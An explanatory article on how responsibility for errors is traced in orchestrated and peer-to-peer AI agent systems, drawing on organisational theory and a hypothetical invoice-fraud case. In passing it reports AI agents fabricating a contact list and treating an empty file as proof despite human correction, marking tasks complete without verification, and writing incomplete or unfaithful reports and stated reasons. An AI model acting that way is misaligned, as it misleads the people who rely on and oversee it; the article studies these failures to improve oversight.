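# Attributing responsibility for errors in orchestrated and peer-to-peer AI agent systems

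## Orchestrated and peer-to-peer agents, and what tracing an error means

Responsibility attribution in multi-agent AI means working out which of several AI agents caused a failed or harmful result they produced together, and who must answer for it. With a single agent, this is mostly a matter of keeping good records. With several, it is more like investigating a failed project at a large firm, where each department did only part of the work. Students of organisations call this difficulty the problem of many hands. How difficult it is depends a good deal on how the designers connected the agents. The main divide is between orchestrated systems, in which one agent directs the rest, and peer-to-peer systems, in which the agents make decisions among themselves.

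### Agents, links and handoffs

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It plans a step, acts on something outside itself (a database, a web browser, a payment system), observes the outcome, and repeats this until the task is done. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared in August for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count software without this loop as an agent, however much of its text comes from a language model. They also warn that words like "planning" and "negotiating" describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The same applies to "reporting" and "deciding".

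One specification can run many times at once, and each running copy counts as a separate agent with its own context (the text available to the model). An investigator who finds only "invoice checker" in a log may be looking at the combined traffic of dozens of copies, one of which went wrong. Every agent should also have a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They might do this through a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file that both can open, so two agents can form a system without ever messaging each other.

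*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) uses "handoff" for the moment when one agent transfers control and the relevant context to another. A wider sense is more useful for tracing errors, so here a handoff is any passing of a task, result or request between agents. Small omissions in a handoff can do real damage. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence of ordinary text. The sentence is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

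### Four ways to connect agents

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, sorts systems into four structures by who communicates with whom. The papers on two newer tools for diagnosing failed runs, *DiLLS* (2026) and *InconLens* (2026), still use the same four.

In a central hub, an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to worker agents, and decides what to do with their results, including whether to carry on, change the plan or stop. ServiceNow, a business-software company, has an orchestrator agent that coordinates specialised agents across a customer's departments. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) describes a strict hub whose specialist agents cannot communicate directly. Each writes its output to a file and returns a reference to it, so that an auditor can link every output to the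 agent that produced it. A hub can also keep a decision log, the orchestrator's own record of its plan, its assignments, the reports it received and the reasons it gave. The log is narrower than a trace, which is the full time-ordered record of every message, tool call and output in a run.

In a layered chain, agents sit in levels or stages and deal mainly with their neighbours. In the sequential mode of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents with job-like roles, a research agent, for instance, finishes its report and passes it to a writing agent. (CrewAI's other mode puts a manager agent in charge of the team, which makes it a hub.) *SARC* (2026), which proposes a way of building governance rules into agent systems, points out that an agent in the middle of a chain is harder to judge because it may never have seen what the principal wanted.

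A peer-to-peer system has no standing coordinator. Agents message each other directly and reach an outcome by negotiating, voting or handing over work. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, supports handovers. In Roitman's example, a triage agent reads a customer's complaint about a double charge and transfers the conversation to a billing agent, which takes over. Roitman classifies an earlier version of the same design as a "swarm", though it has no agent in charge either. Microsoft's AutoGen, which is now becoming the Microsoft Agent Framework according to *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), supports conversations among several agents.

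When peer agents must agree on one answer, they usually take a majority vote, seek consensus, or let a judge agent make the final decision, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). In Roitman's weighted version of voting, the system adds up the weights of the agents behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If every agent has the same weight, the most common answer wins.

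MetaGPT, a framework for software development, introduced the shared message pool for language-model agents. Each agent publishes its messages to the pool and subscribes to the kinds of message that fit its role. Roitman describes a similar design under the older name "blackboard", and his sample code stores an author, a time and a confidence score with every entry. But a new entry replaces the old one, so unless somebody also keeps a history, the board shows who wrote the current value but nothing about earlier ones.

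In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, agents share a chat and files. Reid and colleagues describe how a false claim spread through this pool. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with that name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

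The number four is partly a convention. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) also lists four patterns, but it has no message pool and includes "map-reduce", in which many agents work on pieces of a job in parallel before their results are merged. *SARC* lists five, including markets.

Most deployed systems mix these arrangements; *SARC* states that "real deployments combine them". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes hybrids in which an upper layer plans centrally and the agents below have some freedom in how they carry out the plan. Mixing can also happen within a single task. Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, built a research system with no central authority, in which whichever agent receives a task recruits a team from its peers. The team can then run as a star with an orchestrator, as a chain, or as a mesh. In a mesh, the agents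 each propose a plan, rank all the proposals, drop the lowest-scoring ones and revise the rest until one plan is left. An investigator would have to ask which arrangement produced each decision, because a single run can be orchestrated in some parts and peer-to-peer in others.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination among several agents was rare as of mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems pass a query from a router to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* cites a Gartner figure of a 1,445% rise in inquiries about multi-agent systems between early 2024 and mid-2025, but inquiries measure interest and are weak evidence of what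 companies have running. *InconLens* describes hubs as among the most widely used multi-agent systems.

Hubs are also reputed to be easier to hold to account. Roitman credits them with "clear accountability", because all the decisions are made in one place, and calls peer-to-peer behaviour difficult to trace. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* likewise states that supervision "localizes responsibility" and that collaboration among peers is harder to audit. These engineering judgements are plausible, but "responsibility" has several meanings in them at once.

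### Cause, fault and answerability

Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug because the hospital pharmacist mislabeled the bottle. The injection and the label were both causes of the harm. The nurse made every check the hospital requires, so the pharmacist is at fault. The hospital has to explain itself to the family and pay compensation, although its directors never touched the bottle.

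Cause is about what made the outcome happen. Fault is about who fell short of a standard, so someone must be able to say what the standard was. Answerability is about who must explain the outcome and remedy it. All three can fall on different parties, as they do here, or on the same one.

With AI agents, the questions of who caused a loss, who was at fault and who must answer for it are even more likely to have different answers. An agent can cause a loss by acting correctly on a false report from another agent. It can also be at fault in the limited sense of falling short of its instructions or of what a competent agent would have done, which doesn't imply that it deserves blame. But it cannot answer for the loss. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability are not effective sanctions against an agent, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each one, much as managers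 answer for their staff.

They use two terms, but the nurse's case required three. "Causal attribution" means identifying which agent caused an outcome, and "principal attribution" means identifying who authorised that agent's action. They have no separate term for fault, and their account of principal attribution assumes that someone has already identified the "at-fault agent". That skips a step, because an agent can cause a loss without doing anything wrong.

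### Three ways attribution fails

Failure attribution is the narrower technical task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed or harmful run. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways it can fail.

The record may be incomplete, which is called a failure of traceability. Each agent has information only about its own part of the task, so if nobody logged the handoffs, or if the logs are scattered, an investigator cannot reconstruct the sequence of events. This would have happened with the travel booking if the company had kept the ticket but lost the chatbot's message.

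The record may also be complete while the decisive step remains hard to identify, which they call a failure of classification. A decisive step is, roughly, one that would have made the failed run succeed if it had been corrected. An investigator with every message and file from the AI Village incident would still have to choose among o3 inventing the list, Claude Sonnet creating the empty file, and the other agents being willing to accept a file name as evidence.

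Finally, there may be no decisive step. In what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, the harm emerges from many actions, each reasonable on its own. In one of their examples, agents that keep adapting to one another can shift their working interpretation of a task until it no longer matches what the principal meant, without any of them making an identifiable mistake.

Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping would address the first two failures, and that diffuse causation can only be attributed to the participating agents together. The first claim seems too simple. If the record is already complete, more entries of the same kind won't help anyone identify the decisive step without a way to interpret them. A richer kind of record might help, and elsewhere they recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. Even then, someone has to compare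 the candidate steps and judge between them.

### The invoice case

A hypothetical company uses three agents to check invoices before it pays them. It pays a fraudulent invoice for $48,000. The agents reported as follows.

| Agent | Its report | Was the report correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Clear: the invoice matches an order | No. There was no matching order |
| Vendor agent | Clear: the bank details are acceptable | No. The agent saw that the details had changed and wrongly cleared them |
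| Budget agent | Clear: the funds exist | Yes |

Under the company's rule, two clear reports are enough for payment. All three reports were clear.

The case has two versions. In version A, an orchestrator that may depart from the two-report rule receives the three reports and pays the invoice.

Version B has no orchestrator. The three agents discuss the invoice and then vote simultaneously. Payment requires at least two votes to clear. All three vote to clear, and the money goes out.

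## The problem of many hands in organisations

In the invoice case, an investigator who starts with any one agent soon finds another that also helped to release the money. People who investigate governments and companies have the same difficulty with human beings. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, arguing that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson, a political theorist, was writing about the modern state, but his argument doesn't depend on anything specific to governments.

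### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

People usually get round the problem in one of two ways, and Thompson rejects both.

Under the hierarchical model, whoever stands highest in the chain of authority answers for everything below. But superiors have imperfect control over their subordinates, so it seems wrong to treat a subordinate's act as if the superior had done it. (This objection comes from Wikisum's *Thompson*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the article.) Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a "familiar ritual of command responsibility" in which a leader accepts responsibility, suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, did lose his job over the company's emissions cheating in 2015, but he accepted responsibility while denying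 wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*. The public learned very little from this about who had cheated.

The collective model assigns responsibility to every member equally or to the organisation alone. Everyone is then blamed or everyone is excused, so an official who fought a bad policy is judged the same as one who pushed it through. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a later book of Thompson's essays, Dobel (1988) lists the difference between those two officials among the ordinary moral intuitions that Thompson wants to keep. Another is that people with more knowledge or more power to act bear more responsibility. Blaming the organisation doesn't spare its members, who still feel many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts that courts may fine organisations, but he objects to punishing only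 the organisation.

His own proposal is to judge officials one at a time. An official is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they were not acting in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal condition is "deliberately weak", in a phrase that Dobel quotes. A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without that person's act or omission. Dozens of people might pass this test for a single disaster. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) therefore borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one of many causal factors and being the one we cite as "the cause". Which factor we cite depends partly on what we expected of each person. We may cite an oil executive's failures as a main cause of a disaster because they were a dereliction of duty, even if the executive contributed less to it than the workers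 on the rig. People arguing about "the cause" of a disaster are therefore often already arguing about fault.

In one respect the weak test is too demanding. Officials often plead that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and in a large organisation, where people are replaceable, this is often true. But if the plea excuses one official, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. The same plea could be made for every agent in version B of the invoice case, because the other two votes were enough. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient for the outcome. If one vote in version B is removed, both remaining votes become necessary.

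Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure is not excused if mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. Officials who plead compulsion usually did have choices, but all of them were bad, as they were for Aristotle's sea captain, who had to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. These officials are still responsible for what they chose from the options that were realistically available.

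People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Dobel recounts Thompson's treatment of Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis. Thompson doesn't much blame Beame for what he had to do as mayor to control the crisis. But he gives Beame a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to it, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director.

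Judgements of responsibility come in degrees. Thompson (2004) notes in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the original essay, that even when one official is more responsible than another, it does not follow that they should pay compensation in the same proportion.

Thompson thinks that investigators could pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do, but that it cannot account for all the damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis, which exceeds the sum of the individuals' wrongdoing. He proposes also examining the organisation's design and appointing named overseers with a duty to watch for structural defects and get them fixed. If the overseers neglect this duty, investigators will know whom to blame for the next failure. He admits the irony that appointing overseers adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

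### Bovens's four models

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a sanction. With a large organisation, the forum must first decide who the actor is, and Bovens sets out four ways of choosing.

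Under corporate accountability, the organisation is held responsible as a single actor, so a court does not have to work out which official did what. In the hierarchical model, the person at the top takes the blame in public and then calls subordinates to account in private, so middle managers answer to those above them and demand explanations from those below. In the collective model, any member can be made to answer for the whole organisation. Bovens thinks this can suit a small body such as a cabinet, but hardly a big agency. His example is the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, where it matters a great deal whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them, or was a statistician who just processed data. In the individual model, each person answers in proportion to their own contribution, as a doctor does before a medical tribunal. Bovens considers this model morally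 far more adequate than the hierarchical and collective ones, but it also requires the most inside knowledge, which outsiders rarely have.

If the agents in the invoice case were human clerks, the four models would send the forum to different people.

| Model | Version A, with an orchestrator | Version B, with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The company | The company |
| Hierarchical | The orchestrator | None of the clerks outranks the others, so whoever set up the vote |
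| Collective | Any of the four | Any of the three, including the budget clerk, whose report was correct |
| Individual | The records and vendor clerks for their reports, and the orchestrator for relying on them | The records and vendor clerks for their reports, and all three for their votes |

Adding an orchestrator makes no difference under the corporate model and the most difference under the hierarchical model, which offers no obvious candidate to hold responsible in version B, where there is no orchestrator.

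### Many hands in computing

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. She worried that as computers took over tasks from people, nobody would accept responsibility for a growing number of harms. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit her argument in light of machine learning.

She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented, the habit of blaming the computer, and licence terms under which companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. In her account, the problem of many hands occurs at several levels at once. No one person at a company is in charge of every decision about its software. Separate teams write separate modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. As a result, the events closest to an accident are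 often far from where somebody made the important decision.

An orchestrator doesn't put the decision and the source of the error in the same place. In version A, the hub decides on the payment, but the false reports behind that decision came from the records agent and the vendor agent. Many people also contributed to each of those agents. Cooper and colleagues call this a "recursive turn" in the problem, because developers now build systems on pre-trained models made by other large teams. An investigation of the vendor agent might lead to whoever wrote its instructions, to the company that trained its model, or to whoever decided that the model was suitable for checking bank details. Cooper and colleagues regard this kind of tracing as a technical challenge that people can meet.

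Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the harm, but it had no intentions. People are probably more tempted to blame a computer when it has a job title. In the invoice case, it is true and useful to say "the vendor agent got it wrong", but that answer can cut an inquiry short as effectively as a leader's resignation if the company then stops asking why it relied on the agent.

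### Power, coordination and control

Logicians have tried to pin down how the organisation of a group affects who is responsible for what. In 2007 Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum, whose interest was in systems of software agents, proposed that an organisation has at least three structures where the usual chart shows only one. Each is a set of links between roles:

- A power link allows whoever fills one role to delegate a task to whoever fills another. The delegation places the second party under an obligation to do it.
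- A coordination link allows one role to inform another, for instance that a task now exists or that a colleague has finished an earlier step.
- A control link allows one role to monitor another's work, and to take over a task that has failed.

The links need not all connect the same roles. An internal auditor, for example, can monitor a payments department without being able to give it orders. The model separately assigns agents to roles, so one agent can replace another without changing the structure.

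Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum then distinguish four senses of "responsible". An agent is task-responsible for whatever task its role carries. It is causally responsible if its conduct made the task fail. It is accountable if the organisation originally gave it the task, even if it then delegated the work. It is blameworthy only if it caused the failure and had the knowledge it needed, so an agent that was never told about a task can cause a failure without deserving blame. Causal responsibility, blameworthiness and accountability correspond roughly to cause, fault and answerability, although answerability here is internal to the organisation.

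Suppose that in version A the company makes the orchestrator responsible for paying only genuine invoices, and the orchestrator delegates the bank check to the vendor agent. The vendor agent is causally responsible for the failed check, and it is also blameworthy in the model's sense because it could see the changed details. The orchestrator remains accountable for the check it delegated. In version B the three agents have coordination links, since they discuss the invoice, but no power links. Each agent is task-responsible for its own check. Unless the company gave one of the roles the final decision, no agent is accountable for the payment, and accountability has to be sought among the people who set up the system.

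Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum conclude that the less organised a group is, the more blurred its responsibilities become. This follows partly from their definitions, because if accountability depends on power links, a group without such links has no accountability of that kind. Their conclusion doesn't show that investigators of real peer groups more often fail to identify who was responsible.

De Lima, Royakkers and Dignum later built a formal logic for the problem of many hands. It represents what groups of agents can bring about, what they know, and the power and coordination links between them. Knowledge matters because a company's staff may together have every fact needed to spot a fraud, while no single clerk has more than one. In this logic, a problem of many hands exists when an organisation is responsible for a bad outcome but none of its members can be held responsible. This is stricter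 than Thompson's version, which describes only a difficulty in finding the responsible individuals.

### Does a chain of command solve the problem?

Hierarchy is attractive because it settles in advance who must answer if something goes wrong. A member of the public can know which minister to question without understanding how the ministry works. The minister has the authority to find out what happened, since each level can demand an explanation from the level below. A group of equals has no such default, and a forum that wants answers from it may spend months working out whom to ask.

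All of these advantages concern answerability. A minister who answers for a botched inspection may have had no part in it and no way of knowing about it. A superior knows mostly what subordinates report, so when power links exist without good coordination links, people answer for events they could not see. In version A, the orchestrator received three clear reports and nothing about a change of bank details. Thompson's test for ignorance is still useful here because it depends on whether mistakes of that kind were probable. A new bank account is a well-known warning sign of invoice fraud, so a competent finance manager would want to know whether the details had changed and would not settle for a report that they were "acceptable".

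Delegation can also shift blame away from the person in charge. Suppose a factory manager has to decide whether to stop production for a safety inspection. She and her deputy will both get a bonus if the factory meets its target. She leaves the decision to the deputy, who skips the inspection, and a faulty machine then injures two workers. The workers may well be angry at the deputy, who made the choice.

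But the manager stood to gain just as much, and she could easily have guessed what her deputy would do. She remains accountable in Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum's terms, because the decision was her task before she delegated it. She also could not plead ignorance under Thompson's test. A forum will reach these conclusions only if it looks beyond the person who made the final choice, and a superior may delegate an awkward decision in the hope that the forum will look no further than the deputy.

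Blame can also fall on somebody who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. They made serious errors, but blaming the crash on pilot error alone ignores the design that handed them control in those conditions.

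The invoice company could easily create a crumple zone of its own. Suppose it employs a clerk to approve every payment the orchestrator proposes, several hundred a day, on a screen that shows only the words "three clear reports". The clerk is now formally at the top of the chain and would answer for the $48,000 under the hierarchical model. In the terms of Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum, the clerk has a control link in name but lacks the information to use it.

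A hierarchy therefore always identifies a person or agent to hold responsible for an error. Whether that person or agent could have known about the error and stopped it depends on the other two kinds of link, which a designer has to build separately.

### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this applies directly to AI agents, which divide work, act on partial information and pass tasks down a chain. Thompson's conditions also have rough equivalents if we read them as tests of performance and leave moral blame aside. We can ask whether an agent's output was a cause of the loss, whether the relevant facts were available to it, and whether its instructions or permissions left it any better option.

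Sanctions used in human organisations work less well on AI agents. Reid and colleagues hold that dismissal and liability don't work on agents at all. Cranefield and Oren (2026) are more hopeful in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, arguing that a rational software agent would devote more resources to goals for which it might be sanctioned, and could point out mitigating circumstances if it failed. This assumes that its designers have made it weigh future penalties and that it will still be running when they are applied. Many language-model agents stop when the task ends and keep nothing for the next one, unless a developer gives them a memory or a reputation score, or retrains the model. A sanction that relies on such changes looks more like a repair than a punishment. Agents may be better suited to the earlier stages of accountability that Cranefield and Oren describe, in which one party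 gives an account of its conduct and another questions it.

Knowing which agent did what is useful even when no sanctions will follow. Thompson makes this point about the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that nobody could then tell which offices needed redesigning. He was concerned with preventing the next failure, and that concern applies equally to a system whose parts cannot be punished.

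Agents that run on the same model may share a weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among clerks, who have different training and blind spots. Replacing an agent that made a mistake with another copy may also change nothing. Nor does an agent have a career like Abe Beame's, in which he faced the consequences of his earlier decisions in a later job. The earlier decisions that shape an agent's actions are people's choices about the model's training, its instructions and its permissions.

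Agents can also run again. Nobody can restage a cabinet meeting with one minister absent to see whether the policy would still have passed. With agents, an investigator who has saved the inputs can correct one report and run the rest of the process from that point. The excuse that "someone else would have done it" becomes something to test. One repetition proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and the websites and databases it used may have changed in the meantime. An investigator can also read the exact text that an agent had in front of it, which is rarely possible with an executive who claims not to have known. (The text shows what was available to the agent, and not necessarily what influenced its answer.)

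This advantage depends on access. A minister can send for a subordinate's files, but when an orchestrator has used another company's agent through a paid interface, the investigator may get only the answer that came back. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that when agents delegate across commercial boundaries, the ordinary relations of accountability, such as that between a reviewer and a decision, lose the evidence they rest on. The paper analyses types of system and does not measure any in operation, but its warning about who holds the records is reasonable.

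### Is the AI responsibility gap a new problem?

Philosophers of AI often discuss responsibility gaps, where no single party meets the conditions for being responsible for an outcome. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that AI has not created a new kind of gap. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If we give up on individuals, we have to accept that a collective can itself be a responsible agent, an idea long debated for companies and states. The choice between these depends on how we conceive of AI agency. In the invoice case, looking for individuals leads to the people who trained the model, wrote the agents' instructions and set the payment rule, while treating the collective as responsible leads to the company as a whole, including its software.

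One reply draws on Andreas Matthias, who brought the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about learning machines in 2004. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will later do. If so, a gap could arise even without many hands, with one maker, one user and one machine. Thompson's second condition would not be met, because no human chose the harmful act or could have foreseen it.

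The reply works for truly unexpected failures but is much less convincing for the ordinary errors of language-model agents. Thompson requires only that people could have expected mistakes of the same general kind, and anyone who deploys these agents today should know that they sometimes accept false information or approve things they shouldn't. For most current failures, then, Llorca Albareda seems right that the difficulty is familiar.

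The problem of many hands may also be more tractable than is usually thought. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which is about joint action in general rather than AI, Braham and van Hees (2009) call it "too quick" to conclude that such cases must leave a shortfall in individual responsibility. In the invoice case, somebody at the company decided that two clear reports were enough to release a payment, and that person could have foreseen that both reports might be wrong about the same invoice.

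## Reading an orchestrator's decision log

In version A of the invoice case, an orchestrator received three clear reports and paid $48,000. An investigator would probably start with its decision log, which is short and chronological and comes from the agent that released the money.

### What a decision log contains

Magentic-One, a research system from Microsoft, is an unusually well-documented example. It has an orchestrator and four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *Magentic-One*). The orchestrator keeps two records, called ledgers.

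When a task arrives, the orchestrator fills in the task ledger with the facts it was given or has verified, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its educated guesses. It then writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a worker. Because the ledger lists guesses separately from facts, an investigator can use it to trace a guess that a later report states as fact. The plan is weaker evidence because neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow it. It records what the orchestrator intended at the start, which may not match what happened.

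The progress ledger covers the individual steps. Before each one, the orchestrator answers five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should go next, and what to tell or ask that agent. The last two answers are the assignment. The agent's reply then joins the conversation, which the orchestrator reads before answering the questions again.

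If the team gets stuck in a loop or stalls, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, it writes down what may have gone wrong, updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts, so an investigator needs a separately saved trace to see what a worker's context contained before the revision. At the end, the orchestrator reviews the transcript and the ledger and writes the final answer.

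The ledgers are there mainly to help the system complete its task, and any value they have for accountability is a by-product. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next speaker, with no ledgers, plans or explicit instructions, performance on a set of general-assistant tasks fell by 31%.

Developers can now use the same design in a finished product. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable version in July and described the orchestrator, which it calls the manager, as deciding everything between the goal and the answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software emits the plan and each progress ledger as events that a developer's program can read, and developers can require a person to approve or revise the plan before work starts. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a related research system,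 also asks for the user's approval when the orchestrator changes the plan halfway through. When a plan needed approval, an investigator has to ask who approved it as well as who wrote it.

OpenAI's current multi-agent service produces a different kind of log, which mainly records actions. A main agent can create subagents, message them, wait for them and interrupt them, and each of these actions appears as an item in a stream of events. A developer can look up which agent ran a command that changed a file. But the items can omit the content of messages, and OpenAI warns that the stream is not a full transcript. It also warns that a completed "wait" does not mean the subagent finished its task. A hurried investigator could easily misread "wait for vendor agent: completed" as confirmation that the bank check was complete.

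### A log for version A

Here is how the orchestrator's log might look in the invoice case.

| Stage | What the orchestrator wrote | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Check the order, the bank details and the budget. Pay if at least two reports are clear. | The procedure it meant to follow |
| Assignment | Records agent: find the matching order. Vendor agent: check the bank details. Budget agent: confirm the funds. | Who had which job |
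| Reports received | Records agent: clear, the invoice matches an order. Vendor agent: clear, the bank details are acceptable. Budget agent: clear, the funds exist. | What came back |
| Revision | None. | The plan stayed the same |
| Stated reason | All three checks are clear, so the invoice is safe to pay. | Only which reason it gave |
| Final act | Paid $48,000. | Who released the payment |

A reader can tell from the log within a minute or so that the orchestrator did not forget the bank check, pay before the reports arrived, or overrule a warning from a worker. The log also shows that the orchestrator's own act was one of the causes of the loss.

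*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how agents' brand identities influence orchestrators, includes a checklist for reading a run like this. The reader records the order in which the orchestrator called its subagents, which available subagents it never called, and which response determined the final action. The reader also notes whether a substantive check finished before the action it was meant to protect, since the checklist allows that some checks may be merely "ceremonial". In version A, all three checks came before the payment. Whether the bank check was substantive depends on the vendor agent's work, which the log covers in only one line.

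### What the log leaves out

The log doesn't include the workers' tool results. The vendor agent looked up the supplier and could see that the bank details had changed, but that information stayed in its own context. The records agent's mistake is even harder to diagnose from the log. The agent may have searched the right database and misread the result, searched the wrong one, or never searched at all. These errors need different fixes but would all produce the same line in the log.

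The vendor agent's summary left out the most important fact in the case. The orchestrator received the conclusion, "The bank details are acceptable", but never the evidence for it. This is a normal consequence of how hubs work. *AgentX* (2025) points out that in Magentic-One, an agent sends the next one only its reflections on what its tools returned, not its entire context.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports on their own work with the action logs from 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions the agent had taken. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. These agents were writing up their own sessions, so the figure may not apply to workers reporting to an orchestrator. A low figure is also partly unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

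More worryingly, reports left out more in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code. This is only a correlation, and long, difficult sessions could cause both. Only 5.3% of the claims were about something the agent had *not* done, so a reader of such reports will seldom learn that an agent skipped a check.

Options the orchestrator never considered leave no entry. It could have held the payment, asked the vendor agent what "acceptable" meant, or had someone phone the supplier on a number already on file. The log does not show whether it rejected these options without recording them or never thought of them. A list of the agents and permissions available at the time helps a little, because it shows what the orchestrator could have done. The checklist in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* also requires writing "none" where the orchestrator gave an agent no assignment,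 so that nobody mistakes a blank for missing data.

Some of the missing evidence is in the subagents' own threads. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, the main event stream in its hosted agent service is a condensed view with the start and end of each subagent's work, and each subagent's details are in a separate thread. The company would find the vendor agent's database result there if it knew to look.

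Some other evidence is unavailable to the company. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes an optional advisor, a second model that the main agent can consult before a difficult decision. With some advisor models, the main agent reads the advice in full, but the customer's log contains only a placeholder for it. If the orchestrator had asked such an advisor about the invoice, the company could tell from its log that the orchestrator received advice and when, but not what the advice was.

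### Authority without sight

According to Solozobov, the orchestrator in a hub has nominal authority over the outcome but sees little of its workers' reasoning, while each worker controls its own piece of work but lacks the broader context. An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also notes that specialised workers generally cannot see the full task.

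In version A, the vendor agent may have treated the new bank details as harmless because it assumed another agent had confirmed a genuine order. The orchestrator may have assumed "acceptable" meant unchanged. A changed account and a missing order would have looked alarming together, but no agent had both facts. The log makes it look as if the orchestrator had all the facts, because it lists everything the orchestrator received in one column.

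The asymmetry is more severe in some designs than in others. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives all its workers the fact sheet and the plan, so they have at least some context. Its web-browsing agent sends back a screenshot with its written description. Fourney and colleagues still compare the arrangement to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but relies on the caller to do it and report what is on the screen. In Anthropic's service, a subagent keeps its history after it reports, and the main agent can send it follow-up questions.

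An orchestrator that could have asked and didn't is in a weaker position than one that had no means of asking. "It only knew what the vendor agent told it" explains the payment, but it is a poor defence if one more message would have brought out the change of account. Inadequate checking is apparently common. When Fourney and colleagues sorted the problems in Magentic-One's logs, the second most frequent category was insufficient verification, in which agents marked tasks as complete without thoroughly validating the data. (A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the post-mortems and devised the categories, so this ranking is one model's reading of the logs.)

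*Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that on a complex problem, the workers' inputs and outputs can overwhelm the orchestrator. Sending it summaries instead keeps the volume manageable, but some evidence is lost.

### Can we believe the stated reasons?

The explanation an orchestrator logs for a decision may not be what led to it, even if it sounds sensible. An orchestrator might log "All three checks are clear, so the invoice is safe to pay" when two clear reports would have been enough, or when it would have paid on almost any reports because the invoice had the word "urgent" at the top.

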